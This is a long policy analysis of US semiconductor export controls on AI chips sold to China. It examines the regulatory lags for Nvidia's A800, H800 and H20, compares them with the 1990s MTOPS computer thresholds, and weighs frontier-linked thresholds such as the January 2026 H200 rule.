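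In its October 2023 revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it had learned that certain uncontrolled chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". In its summary of the revision, BIS attributed the removal of the interconnect test to public comments, recent technology and an analysis of the old rule's effect on security. Without that test, the A800 and H800 needed licences because their total processing performance (TPP) already exceeded 4,800. BIS added the performance density test to stop buyers from combining larger numbers of small data-centre chips.

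CSIS faults the 2022 rule for underestimating what a buyer could do with many weaker chips and for relying too much on interconnect speed. It also argues that manufacturers could sell chips with "configurable" speeds and let customers raise them later. The A800 is poor evidence for this argument, because the 2022 rule already covered programmable chips and Nvidia had designed the A800 with that provision in mind.

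BIS must have noticed the A800 quickly, because the press described the chip a month after BIS announced the rule. BIS then had to answer 43 public comments on 78 topics, and it consulted its advisory committees at length about the new limits. The workload shows in one reply, which states that BIS kept the interconnect test although the new control omits it. BIS does not publish the date on which it decides to act, so outsiders can't tell how much of the eleven months after the press reports went to deciding and how much to drafting. The government shortened the last step by telling Nvidia on 23 October 2023 to stop shipping the H800 immediately, although the revised rule was not due to take effect until 17 November.

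The delay also let Nvidia bring out a more powerful chip, the H800, which had three times the A800's TPP. Nvidia announced it about four months after the A800 had shown that the interconnect test didn't work. If BIS had dropped the test that winter, Nvidia would have had no reason to make the H800.

### The H20, 2023 to 2025

After the revision, Nvidia had to cut arithmetic performance instead of interconnect speed. Its next chip for China, the H20, had the H100's full interconnect rate of 900 gigabytes per second, which the rule no longer limited, but a much lower TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the lower tier of controls begins. Its die was the size of the H100's, so its performance density was 2.9, below 3.2, the lowest limit that applied to a chip with its TPP. Exporters therefore did not even have to give the advance notice required for chips in the lower tier.

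Nvidia did not cut the memory bandwidth, which was 4,000 gigabytes per second against the H100's 3,350. The consequences follow from a standard tool for analysing chips, the roofline model, which Gupta and Reddie recommend that officials use to justify thresholds:

speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" is the number of calculations a job performs for each byte it reads from memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads essentially all the model's weights and performs one multiplication and one addition with each. If each weight occupies one byte, a chip serving a single user performs two operations per byte.

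- On the H100, memory allows 3.35 × 2 = 6.7 trillion operations per second, against a peak of about 1,980 trillion.
- On the H20, memory allows 4 × 2 = 8 trillion, against a peak of 296 trillion.

The H20 is about 19% faster than the H100, and both chips use less than 3% of their arithmetic capacity. The Institute for Progress, citing the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, similarly reports that the H20 is 20% faster at inference (running a trained model). It adds that the H100 is much better for the main phase of training.

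The comparison assumes that memory bandwidth is the bottleneck. Operators usually serve many users together, so each weight read from memory is used for several users at once. In this simple model, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 simultaneous users, the H100 overtakes it at about 44, and with several hundred users the H100 is nearly seven times as fast. In practice the crossover comes later, because the chip must also read each user's stored conversation from memory. But processing a long prompt is mostly arithmetic, so the H100 is much faster at it. The 20% figure is fair for generating text when memory bandwidth is the limit, but too favorable to the H20 as an average over all inference.

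SemiAnalysis published its comparison, which described the H20's advantage, on 9 November 2023, eight days before the revised rule took effect. That December the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned companies against redesigning AI chips around a particular limit. CSIS quotes her as saying that if they did, she would "control it the very next day". The H20 remained free of licence requirements for another sixteen months.

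In early April 2025, according to reports cited by the Institute for Progress, officials had new controls on the H20 ready, but the administration backed away from them after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago. About a week later, Nvidia disclosed that the government had restricted H20 exports after all. The final delay therefore came from deciding whether to impose the controls, which had already been drafted.

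The US government did not need to publish a new rule to restrict H20 sales because it relied on its existing ban on supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers. That ban covers systems that reach 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion operations per second) on 32-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet, which takes about 2,700 H20s. The Institute for Progress had just argued that Chinese companies with $16 billion of H20s on order would have to split them among nearly 500 small clusters to comply. BIS could have used the same power at any point in the previous year. It later allowed limited H20 sales.

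### Comparing the lags

| | A800 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Nvidia cut | interconnect, 600 to 400 GB/s | interconnect, 900 to 300 GB/s | arithmetic, TPP about 15,800 to 2,368 |
| Public by | November 2022 | March 2023 | November 2023 |
| Restricted | October 2023 | October 2023 | April 2025 |
| Lag | 11 months | 7 months | 17 months |
| Sales in the interval | no chip count; perhaps $400 million a quarter for Nvidia's affected China sales | included in the A800 figure | about 1 million chips, with 1.3 million more on order |
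| Source | Fortune, from a company disclosure | the same | Institute for Progress, from press and analysts' estimates |
| Main uncertainty | a forecast from before the controls | the same | production, not deliveries; assumed price |

The figure for the A800 and H800 is weak. Fortune (2023) reports that in August 2022, when the coming controls threatened its business in China, Nvidia disclosed $400 million in expected quarterly sales. That is $1.6 billion a year, which would buy 100,000 to 270,000 chips at the A100 prices that Gupta and Reddie give (about $6,000 to $15,000, depending on memory). The true number could be well outside that range, because the forecast predates ChatGPT and the rush for AI chips that followed, and the H800 cost more than the A100.

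The H20 count is firmer, though still an estimate. The Institute for Progress uses analysts' figures for Nvidia's 2024 output, one million chips, as the number already in China. It gets the further 1.3 million by dividing reported orders of at least $16 billion by an assumed price of $12,000 a chip. At $10,000 the same orders would mean 1.6 million chips, and at $15,000 fewer than 1.1 million. The April restriction came before Nvidia could fill most of these orders, so they indicate how many more H20s would have reached China if the rule had come later.

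### Whether the lag mattered

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual evidence that it did. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, in less than two months on 2,048 H800s, which comes to at most about 3 million chip-hours. That figure covers one training run and excludes the experiments that came before it. The Institute for Progress states that the great majority of the chips behind V3 and its successor R1 were H800s and H20s. This claim rests on a SemiAnalysis estimate, since DeepSeek has not published a full inventory of its chips.

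Nvidia sold these chips legally. The Institute for Progress suspects that DeepSeek's cluster still broke the supercomputer rule, but the cluster's published size doesn't support this. If the H800 kept the H100's speed of about 67 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, 2,048 of them would reach about 137 petaflops, well under the rule's limit of 200. The cluster could have broken the rule only if DeepSeek had more chips in the same place.

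On one view, Chinese laboratories got much of their computing power from chips sold in the intervals between rules. Chips stay in use for years after a rule stops their sale, and V3 appeared fourteen months after the last legal H800 shipment. Estimates for the H20 also support this view. In early 2025 the Institute for Progress estimated that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, ran inference at about 60% of the H100's speed, and that Huawei might have stockpiled enough parts for around a million of them. Those would equal 600,000 H100s for inference, while a million H20s, assumed to be 20% faster than the H100, would equal 1.2 million. By these estimates, the H20s Nvidia produced for China in a single year had twice the inference capacity of everything Huawei could build from its stockpile.

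The opposing view is that the controls worked because the permitted chips were weak enough. DeepSeek's chief executive said that his company had never lacked money and that the bans on advanced chips were its real problem. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster about 1% of the size of the American company xAI's Colossus data centre, which held 200,000 chips by April 2025. The Institute for Progress accepts part of this argument and thinks Chinese companies would have moved much faster with full access to Nvidia's best chips.

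The argument that these chips were weak is stronger for the H20 than for the H800. BIS concluded that chips such as the H800, which its 2022 rule did not restrict, were nearly as good for training as the restricted ones. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, so it is a poor choice for large training runs, though not an impossible one. Tencent's published code for its Hunyuan-Large model mentions H20s, but the accompanying instructions cover only fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its main training.

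It is harder to judge whether a shorter lag would have changed much. V3 needed so few chips that DeepSeek could probably have bought them even if BIS had acted within two or three months. V3 is therefore evidence of the effect of permitting H800 sales at all, but offers little evidence about the effect of each additional month. For the H20, the length of the lag clearly mattered. At a million chips a year, or about 83,000 a month, acting six months earlier would have blocked roughly half a million, provided that buyers had no warning and couldn't bring their orders forward. Nvidia was also selling everything it could make, so the factory capacity used for H20s could have produced better chips for American customers.

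### From training to inference

In October 2023 BIS had good reason to regulate AI chips by their arithmetic performance. The stated purpose of its revised rule was to control chips for AI training, and training large models was then the main way to make AI more capable. In February 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that inference made up 40% of the use of his company's chips, up from 10% six or seven years earlier. In early 2025 analysts cited by the Institute for Progress forecast that by 2026 inference would use 4.5 times as much computing power as training, or about 82% of the two combined.

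Part of the increase comes from serving more users, and the rest from changes in how companies build models. Since OpenAI's o1 appeared in September 2024, "reasoning" models have improved their answers by working through a problem at length before replying, which takes far more computation per question. Developers also run models to produce synthetic training data, and in reinforcement learning a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. All of this is text generation, at which the H20 beat the H100.

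Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues more broadly that American and European AI laws, including the American chip controls, rest on the assumption that models improve mainly through ever larger training runs. If capability comes increasingly from inference, such rules become less effective just as new risks appear. Caputo relied partly on reports of diminishing gains from larger training runs, which he acknowledged other researchers dispute. The case against a pure TPP limit holds even if those reports are wrong, as long as inference takes a growing share of AI computing.

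The effect on the H20's value can be worked out roughly. Let w be the share of a company's work that is inference, measured in hours on an H100. If the H20 runs inference 1.2 times as fast and everything else 0.15 times as fast, then

value of one H20 in H100s = 1 / (w/1.2 + (1 − w)/0.15)

With w at 10%, the H20 is worth 0.16 of an H100, and at Huang's 40% it is worth 0.23. At the forecast 82% it is worth 0.53, more than three times its value at 10%, although the chip and its TPP are the same. These figures somewhat overstate the H20's value, because some inference is not limited by memory. But a company that also owns other chips can reserve its H20s for the work that suits them, where each is worth more than an H100.

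The date when the measure became wrong is therefore a matter of judgement. The H20's specifications were public in November 2023, but the importance of inference became clear only later. The Institute for Progress wrote in April 2025 that engineers in the field had understood this importance for almost a year. Counting from when they understood it, the lag was less than a year instead of 17 months, and much of the earlier delay seems due to a reasonable failure to predict how important inference would become.

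The delay after December 2024 is harder to excuse. That month BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, which shows that it understood the value of memory, yet Chinese companies could still buy the same kind of memory attached to an H20. The Institute for Progress proposed two remedies. BIS could control any data-centre chip packaged with memory that would itself need a licence if sold separately, which would reuse existing definitions. Or it could add memory bandwidth to the criteria for controlling chips, which would take more drafting but give officials a threshold they could adjust later.

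In September 2023, Gupta and Reddie suggested a timetable for such repairs, with new threshold values every two years and a review of the measures themselves every five, both with advice from a panel of outside experts. BIS promised only to review its limits on an ongoing basis. A fixed calendar would have forced decisions that officials can otherwise postpone, but this one sets the longer interval for the more urgent problem, the choice of measure, which Nvidia exploited in both cases. Counted from October 2022, the first review of measures would fall in October 2027, long after the interconnect test had failed.

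Automatic changes to the TPP limit would not have caught these chips in time either. The H800 was already more than three times over that limit and escaped control because its interconnect speed was below a separate limit. To catch the H20, BIS would have had to lower its TPP limits below the chip's 2,368, and Nvidia could have responded by reducing arithmetic speed again. In the simple model above, an H20 with half the arithmetic speed and the same memory would generate text just as fast for up to 18 users at a time.

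## Raising thresholds as technology spreads: computer exports in the 1990s

Gupta and Reddie's proposal to revise chip thresholds on a schedule has a partial precedent. Between 1992 and 2002 the US government raised its export threshold for high-performance computers seven times, from 195 to 190,000 million theoretical operations per second, because ordinary computers kept catching up with the machines it wanted to control. The controls covered China and several other countries, and were meant to keep those machines out of work on nuclear weapons, missiles, code-breaking and submarine detection.

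### Measuring a whole computer

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, agreed to control exports of the ten or so fastest machines, which they listed by name. They replaced the list with a numerical threshold in 1991. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense departments, traced this history.

The threshold was set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure the Western allies had adopted for export controls in 1990. Like total processing performance (TPP), MTOPS depends only on hardware specifications and adjusts for the length of the numbers a machine handles. It also counts operations other than floating-point arithmetic, so officials could rate desktop computers and supercomputers on one scale.

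Processor makers supplied figures to the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, which has since become the Government Accountability Office. Their estimates for Intel's Pentium III, printed in GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), follow a simple pattern:

MTOPS of a machine with n processors ≈ 2.33 × clock speed in MHz × (1 + 0.857 × (n − 1))

A 550 MHz processor rates about 1,283. Each additional processor in the same machine adds about 86% of that, so an eight-processor machine rates about 8,980, or seven times as much as a single processor. The formula leaves out memory speed and the time processors spend exchanging data.

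### Seven increases in ten years

From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 contained countries where officials saw a risk of weapons proliferation or diversion, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The table gives the performance levels above which a computer bound for China needed a licence. They come from Goodman and colleagues, GAO and the Congressional Research Service report *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

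| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers, or advance notice (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| February 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, from January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500, from August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000, with the notice level following in February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
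| January 2002 | 190,000, from March 2002 | 190,000, from March 2002 |

The first two rows are not strictly comparable with the rest because they mark where the special rules for supercomputers began, and until late 1993 some weaker machines needed licences too. From 1996 to 2002 the civilian level rose 27-fold, or about 73% a year. That was somewhat faster than the 62% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for Nvidia's data-centre chips.

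The increases came unevenly. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called static supercomputer thresholds obsolete and discussed indexing them instead. In early 1993, when President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics, an employee asked him to lift the limit because the company's new workstations exceeded it. The administration wanted 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would agree only to 1,500, and the change took until February 1994. After the 1996 increase, the civilian level stayed the same for three and a half years, then rose five times within 30 months.

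### Controllability and foreign availability

Officials had two possible reasons for raising a threshold. The first was foreign availability. Under the Export Administration Act, which then governed these exports, this meant that restricted countries could freely get comparable goods from outside the United States in quantities large enough to make the controls ineffective. The second was that American goods had become uncontrollable because officials and sellers could no longer keep track of them at a tolerable cost.

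Goodman and colleagues built their method mainly on controllability. They argued that a computer becomes harder to control under these conditions:

- it is small and easy to move;
- it is old enough for a second-hand market to exist;
- its owner can add processors without the maker's help;
- the maker has sold many units (companies' estimates of how many they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand);
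- dealers and other intermediaries sell it;
- the basic version is cheap.

They judged that a widely sold model became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped. The lower bound for a threshold was the performance of the best uncontrollable model or the best machine that restricted countries already had, whichever was higher. Controls below that level would burden American companies without keeping much from anyone.

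For the upper bound, they asked people who ran military programs what computer each task needed at a minimum. The threshold had to stay below the least demanding important task that uncontrollable machines could not yet perform. If L is the lower bound and U the upper bound, a threshold T makes sense only if

L ≤ T < U

The minimum computing performance needed for a given task tends to fall as software improves, while L rises with the market, so export controls eventually can't keep that performance out of reach. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a common example, the F-22 fighter, which engineers designed on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By late 1999, a single Pentium III processor exceeded that rating.

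### Working the numbers for 1995

1. Lower bound. The most powerful uncontrollable machines in mid-1995 were systems such as the Silicon Graphics Challenge. The company had sold several thousand, and customers could upgrade them without its help. Machines built in China, Russia and India were weaker. Goodman and colleagues put L at about 4,200 MTOPS.
2. Upper bound. Few military tasks needed between 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS. A group of them began at about 7,000, including the development of acoustic sensors and some radar imaging, so U was about 7,000.
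3. Choice within the range. A threshold of 4,200 would have caught everything controllable but gone out of date within a year. A threshold just under 7,000 would have given up very few additional tasks and lasted longer.
4. Next years. They expected L to reach 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, which would overtake the tasks at 7,000. The next group, at 10,000 to 15,000, included military weather forecasting and the simulation of nuclear blasts. The sensible range for 1997 was therefore about 7,600 to 10,000. They also expected L to pass 16,000 before 2000, and the second group would then be lost as well.

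In January 1996 the government set the civilian level for tier 3 at 7,000 MTOPS, the top of the range for 1995. Goodman and colleagues had advised recalculating the bounds at least once a year, because few detailed projections would stay accurate for longer. The 7,000 level stood until July 1999, although they had forecast that uncontrollable machines would pass it in 1997. By October 1999, according to GAO, an eight-processor Pentium machine exceeded the old civilian level, though not the 12,300 MTOPS that had replaced it in July. Single processors from AMD and Motorola exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS level that still applied to military buyers.

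The July 1999 increase set thresholds of 6,500 and 12,300 MTOPS, roughly matching the machines with four and eight Pentium processors that Intel expected to be on the market a year later, at 6,250 and 12,251 MTOPS. Tying the thresholds to forecast products kept the rule useful for longer, but a wrong forecast would have made them too high or too low.

### Congress's waiting period

Congress worried that the 1996 rules let computers reach weapons laboratories. IBM machines had gone to a Russian nuclear weapons centre, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. A Sun Microsystems computer had turned up at a Chinese military institute in Changsha.

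The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, passed in November 1997, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending tier 3 countries any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise the threshold, but only after sending Congress a report on foreign availability, every significant potential military use, and the effect of those uses on national security. The new threshold took effect six months after the report.

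The wait applied to the notice level but not to the civilian licence level, so the two could change on different dates even when they were announced together. The licence threshold rose to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, while the notice level stayed at 12,500 until the following February. Between those dates, an American company could sell China a 20,000 MTOPS computer without a licence, but it still had to give notice, and it would have needed a licence if any of the four departments objected.

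In October 2000 Congress shortened the wait to 60 days. McLoughlin and Fergusson connect this cut to a separate 120-day notice for moving a country out of tier 3, but the dates of the next changes suggest that the cut applied to thresholds. The threshold increase announced on 2 January 2002 took effect on 5 March, about 60 days later, whereas Latvia's move out of tier 3, announced the same day, required a 180-day wait.

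The length of the wait mattered because the market was moving fast. If the right threshold grows by 73% a year, a level that is correct on the day of the report is 9% too low after 60 days and 24% too low after six months. Officials could offset this by setting the threshold higher in anticipation of growth, as they did in 1999. The wait gave Congress time to object, although Congress did not block any of the increases.

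The act's inspection threshold caused more trouble. Officials had to check in person on every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sent to tier 3, and Congress did not link that level to the notice level until October 1999. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that about 700 inspections were outstanding, some of them for computers no longer advanced enough to be controlled. President Clinton had recommended repealing the act's computer provisions as he left office, but the House rejected a repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

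### Were the increases justified?

GAO reviewed the increases from 1996 to 2002 and repeatedly found the reasons for them inadequate. In *Export Controls* (1998), it accepted that computers were improving quickly but wrote that the 1995 study by Goodman and colleagues had offered no empirical evidence that machines below 7,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study had not estimated what tracking them would cost. It described how the American military used powerful computers but not what China or Russia could do with them, although the government had asked for that assessment. Officials also could not explain the 2,000-MTOPS threshold for military buyers, which was less than half the study's lower bound.

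The auditors also found little foreign competition. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated overseas sales, and Japan and Germany had similar controls. China's best confirmed machines, built with American technology, reached about 2,500 MTOPS. American makers reported losing no sales to foreign rivals in tier 3 countries, according to the testimony in GAO's *Export Controls*.

The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a Cold War concept that made little sense in globalised markets. It said it had relied on the rapid pace of technological change, the computers' wide availability, the difficulty of controlling them and the limited number of military uses that needed them. *Testimony of William A. Reinsch* (1998) defended the policy to senators on the same premise of rapid progress. GAO answered that Commerce's own annual report that year had called setting levels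 above foreign availability "the key to effective export controls".

Much of this dispute came from there being two reasons to raise a threshold. A country might be able to buy equal machines elsewhere, or the United States might be unable to keep American machines from reaching it. China could not buy an equal machine elsewhere, which supported GAO, but Commerce had the stronger argument on the second point. The Russian and Chinese cases showed that machines did get past the controls, and GAO itself recorded in 1999 that ordinary processors had passed the military limit. GAO was right, however, that Commerce had asserted the cost of control without measuring it. When GAO asked for cases in which restricted countries had illegally upgraded American computers, the agencies produced none.

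Goodman and Peter Wolcott, with Patrick Homer, updated the analysis in 1998 in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, but they too concluded that nobody had enough information to tell which countries could use such computers productively. The President's report of July 1999 did not include the assessment of national security effects that the act required, and instead discussed the importance of a strong American computer industry. It did not define "widely available" or "uncontrollable", so GAO's auditors could not test the levels it proposed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found the January 2001 increase inadequately justified as well.

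The last increase is the clearest case of officials raising the threshold on a weak justification. Between July 1999 and January 2002 the civilian level rose about 15-fold. Faster Intel processors accounted for less than a fourfold rise, from 1,750 MTOPS for the Pentium to 6,500 for the new Itanium. The rest came from officials basing the level on a server with 32 processors instead of eight. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis. IT World Canada reported the auditors' findings that the expected spread of 32-processor servers "has not materialized" and that only one of the ten companies they surveyed had such an Itanium machine. Hewlett-Packard's largest had 16 processors. A 16-processor server would have rated about 95,000 MTOPS, barely above the 85,000 already in force.

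### Clusters and the new measure

The threshold applied to individual machines, but by 2000 buyers could link many small computers into a cluster that exceeded it. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the licence threshold was 28,000. The combined ratings of 41 desktop computers with 733 MHz Pentium processors would reach 70,000 MTOPS. Much of the necessary software was free on the internet.

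Adding up the performance of a cluster's computers exaggerates what the cluster can do. Goodman and colleagues noted that ordinary networks had 10 to 100 times less bandwidth and more delay than the connections inside a supercomputer. Clusters did well on work that splits into independent pieces, such as image analysis, but poorly on weather prediction, where processors must constantly exchange results. For this reason the 1995 study did not use clusters to set its lower bound. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were also harder to run than to build.

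MTOPS could not separate the computers that mattered from those that did not. Two systems with the same rating could differ greatly in memory and connections, and MTOPS could not rate clusters of networked computers. A Commerce advisory committee examined three alternative measures, but none would have solved the cluster problem. GAO recommended that an expert panel study the whole control system. Commerce and Defense replied that they were already reviewing these questions, but they supplied no documents when GAO asked for them. Supporters of MTOPS argued that an imperfect measure everyone knew was better than none.

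In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control group that had succeeded the Cold War committee, approved a replacement metric called adjusted peak performance, and the United States adopted it in 2006. It counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, which scientific simulations use, and is measured in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second). Counting in teraflops focused attention on machines that were still rare. By 2004 a new desktop computer rated 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, while the fastest supercomputer in January 2005 ran at 92 teraflops.

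Critics told Congress that this only replaced one measure of speed with another. They were right about clusters, because a buyer could still link machines that were each below the new limit. But the measure is still used in the limit on whole computers, which was due to rise from 29 to 70 in 2022. It suits AI poorly, because AI chips run fastest on numbers with far fewer bits than those it counts.

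### What carries over to AI chips

The lower bound applies to AI chips almost unchanged. Gaming cards that pass 4,800 TPP raise the same question as the Pentium machines that passed 7,000 MTOPS, which is whether the rule should still cover a mass-market product. Clusters matter even more now than in the 1990s, when buyers linked desktop computers as a cheap substitute for a supercomputer. AI developers routinely train on thousands of linked chips, and Nvidia sells fast connections along with the chips. A limit on each chip therefore constrains total computing power less than a limit on each supercomputer did in 1995.

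The upper bound is harder to apply to AI chips. Goodman and colleagues could look for tasks that needed a known minimum of computing power, such as a radar calculation that had to finish in time. AI has few such tasks, because more computing power generally allows a better model or more users. Sullivan's 2022 goal of keeping as large a lead as possible has no upper bound of this kind. The 1990s method can therefore show when a control has become futile, but not how much computing power would be too much to sell.

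By the six conditions for losing control, AI chips look harder to control than the computers of 1995. They are smaller and cheaper than a supercomputer, resellers handle them, owners can add more of them, and new generations arrive every year or two, which adds to the second-hand supply. Companies in 1995 thought they might lose track of a few thousand machines, whereas Nvidia now makes millions of AI chips a year.

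Production is easier to control today than it was in the 1990s. Intel, AMD, Motorola and others then sold powerful processors by the million for ordinary computers, and most tier 3 buyers could get the parts for a four- or eight-processor machine without a licence. Export rules on finished machines could do little about that. Today a handful of companies design and make most of the advanced AI chips sold outside China, along with their memory. Governments can restrict the chips, the memory and the chipmaking machines at those few points, so restricted countries can struggle to build an equivalent even when a product is widely sold. This advantage is greatest before the first sale. Once a chip has passed through two or three resellers, officials face much the same tracking problem that Goodman and colleagues described.

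## Thresholds set relative to the best American chip

In the 1990s, officials raised the limits on computers because machines below the new limits had become too common to track. A frontier-linked threshold instead rises because the best American chip improves. Officials choose a delay in years or chip generations, and China may buy the chips that were the best that long ago. The Biden administration rejected this "sliding scale" in 2022. The Trump administration partly returned to it in January 2026, when it opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

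### One and two generations of delay

With a delay of d years, the threshold today equals the performance of the best American chip d years ago:

T(t) = F(t − d)

If F grows by a factor g each year, then

F/T = gᵈ

The ratio stays constant as long as g does, while T rises as fast as F. At the 62% annual growth that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a two-year delay keeps the best American chip 2.6 times as fast as the best one China can buy, and a four-year delay keeps it 6.9 times as fast. With either delay, the performance China can buy doubles every 17 months.

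Nvidia has released a new generation about every two years, so officials could also measure the delay in generations. The table uses TPP and starts from the V100, Nvidia's 2017 data-centre chip.

| Year | Best American chip (F) | T, one generation behind | F/T | T, two generations behind | F/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | H100, 15,800 | A100, 4,992 | 3.2 | V100, 2,000 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | B200, 40,000 | H100, 15,800 | 2.5 | A100, 4,992 | 8.0 |
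| 2026 | Rubin, 100,000 to 200,000 | B200, 40,000 | 2.5 to 5 | H100, 15,800 | 6.3 to 12.7 |

With either delay, the level on sale to China would have risen about eightfold in four years. The fixed threshold stayed at 4,800 while F/T rose from 3.3 to at least 21.

Sales under such a threshold, T, reduce the American lead per chip only if T is above C, the performance of the best Chinese chip. In that case, they divide the lead by T/C. If C is the Ascend 910C's TPP of 12,032, the best American chip in 2026 was 8 to 17 times as fast as the best Chinese one. Selling China chips one generation old would have cut that lead to between 2.5 and 5 times, while selling chips two generations old would have cut it by only about a quarter.

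The two-generation delay also leaves little to sell to China. Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, announced that the first version of the Ascend 960 would launch in the first quarter of 2027, according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. Its planned TPP of about 16,000 would match the H100's. A threshold that lets China buy only what Huawei already makes protects the American lead, but Chinese companies then have no reason to choose Nvidia unless Huawei chips are in short supply.

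Any frontier-linked rule also needs a definition of the frontier. Nvidia released the B300 a year after the B200, with 40% higher TPP, and under a "two generations behind" rule officials would have to decide whether it counts as a new generation. Counting in years avoids that problem, but officials would still have to decide whether to count from a chip's announcement or its first shipment. Chip designers can also raise F by putting more silicon in one package. In 2028, according to Epoch AI, TSMC plans for its largest packages to be 14 times the area that a lithography machine can print at once, up from 5.5 times in 2026. T would rise d years later, even if performance per square millimetre of silicon had improved much less.

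Memory bandwidth needs a longer delay than computing speed to preserve the same lead. It grows by about 23% a year, so a two-year delay gives a 1.5-fold lead and a four-year delay gives a 2.3-fold lead. With a two-year delay on both measures, the United States would keep a much smaller advantage over China in running models than in training them.

### The case for selling older chips

In July 2025, when the administration was letting Nvidia resume sales of the H20, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that China would get America's "fourth best" chip. He said the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar when the President approved the H200, argued that Washington keeps more leverage if Chinese AI runs on American chips than if controls push China to build its own, according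 to Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026) in Lawfare. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors.

The argument concerns software as well as sales. Developers write most AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and have to adapt them to run well on Huawei's chips, which use a less mature platform called CANN. If Chinese companies can buy Nvidia chips, fewer of their engineers will learn CANN, find its faults and help Huawei fix them. Huawei also loses revenue it would otherwise spend on developing its next chip, while Nvidia gains revenue to develop its own.

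Two parts of this reasoning conflict. Chinese companies will build on American chips only if they expect the supply to continue, but Washington has leverage only if they fear it might stop. A published delay could ease the conflict by making the supply predictable, but it would also reduce Washington's leverage.

ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank, applied the commercial argument to the H20. It accepted that the government should keep advanced chips out of China's military systems, but thought the April 2025 restriction went too far and noted that Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from the restriction. It also called the H20 comparable to the H100, which is true for generating text but not for training, so the comparison understates what the controls withheld.

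Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, makes the fullest case for a moving threshold in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*. He considers three options: banning all AI chips, keeping the existing thresholds, or adopting a clearer sliding scale based on performance, with guardrails. He favours adaptive thresholds, which officials would update regularly with help from a standing technical advisory process. This would let American companies stay in the Chinese market and keep some view of what Chinese engineers were doing, while the newest chips remained off limits. One of his examples of limits becoming outdated is the 2022 controls on chip factories, which treated 16- and 14-nanometre processes as "advanced" when leading manufacturers were already at 7 and 5.

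That evidence supports regular revision but doesn't settle how far behind the frontier the threshold should be. A threshold with a one-year delay tracks technology as well as one with a six-year delay, so the choice between them depends on how much harm older chips can do and how much dependence they create.

### The limits in the January 2026 rule

The January rule left the licence threshold at 4,800 but added two limits to the licence review policy. The text from the Bureau of Industry and Security provides for case-by-case review of exports to China and Macau if a chip's TPP is less than 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. If a chip fails either condition, officials still presume denial.

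| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Meets both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
| Nvidia B30A | nearly 30,000 | about 4,000 | no |
| Nvidia B300 | about 56,000 | 8,000 | no |

Because the rule joins its limits with "and", a chip like the B30A, which passes the memory test but fails the arithmetic test, does not qualify for case-by-case review. *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire's critique for the Council on Foreign Relations, joins the limits with "or". With that wording, the B30A would have qualified.

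The table also suggests that BIS picked two chips a step behind the newest and set the limits just high enough to cover them. Both limits are just above AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example alongside the H200. In January the best American chip was the B300, so F/T for approved buyers was 56,000/21,000, or 2.7, almost exactly what a two-year delay would produce at 62% growth. The memory limit was much looser, at 81% of the B300's bandwidth.

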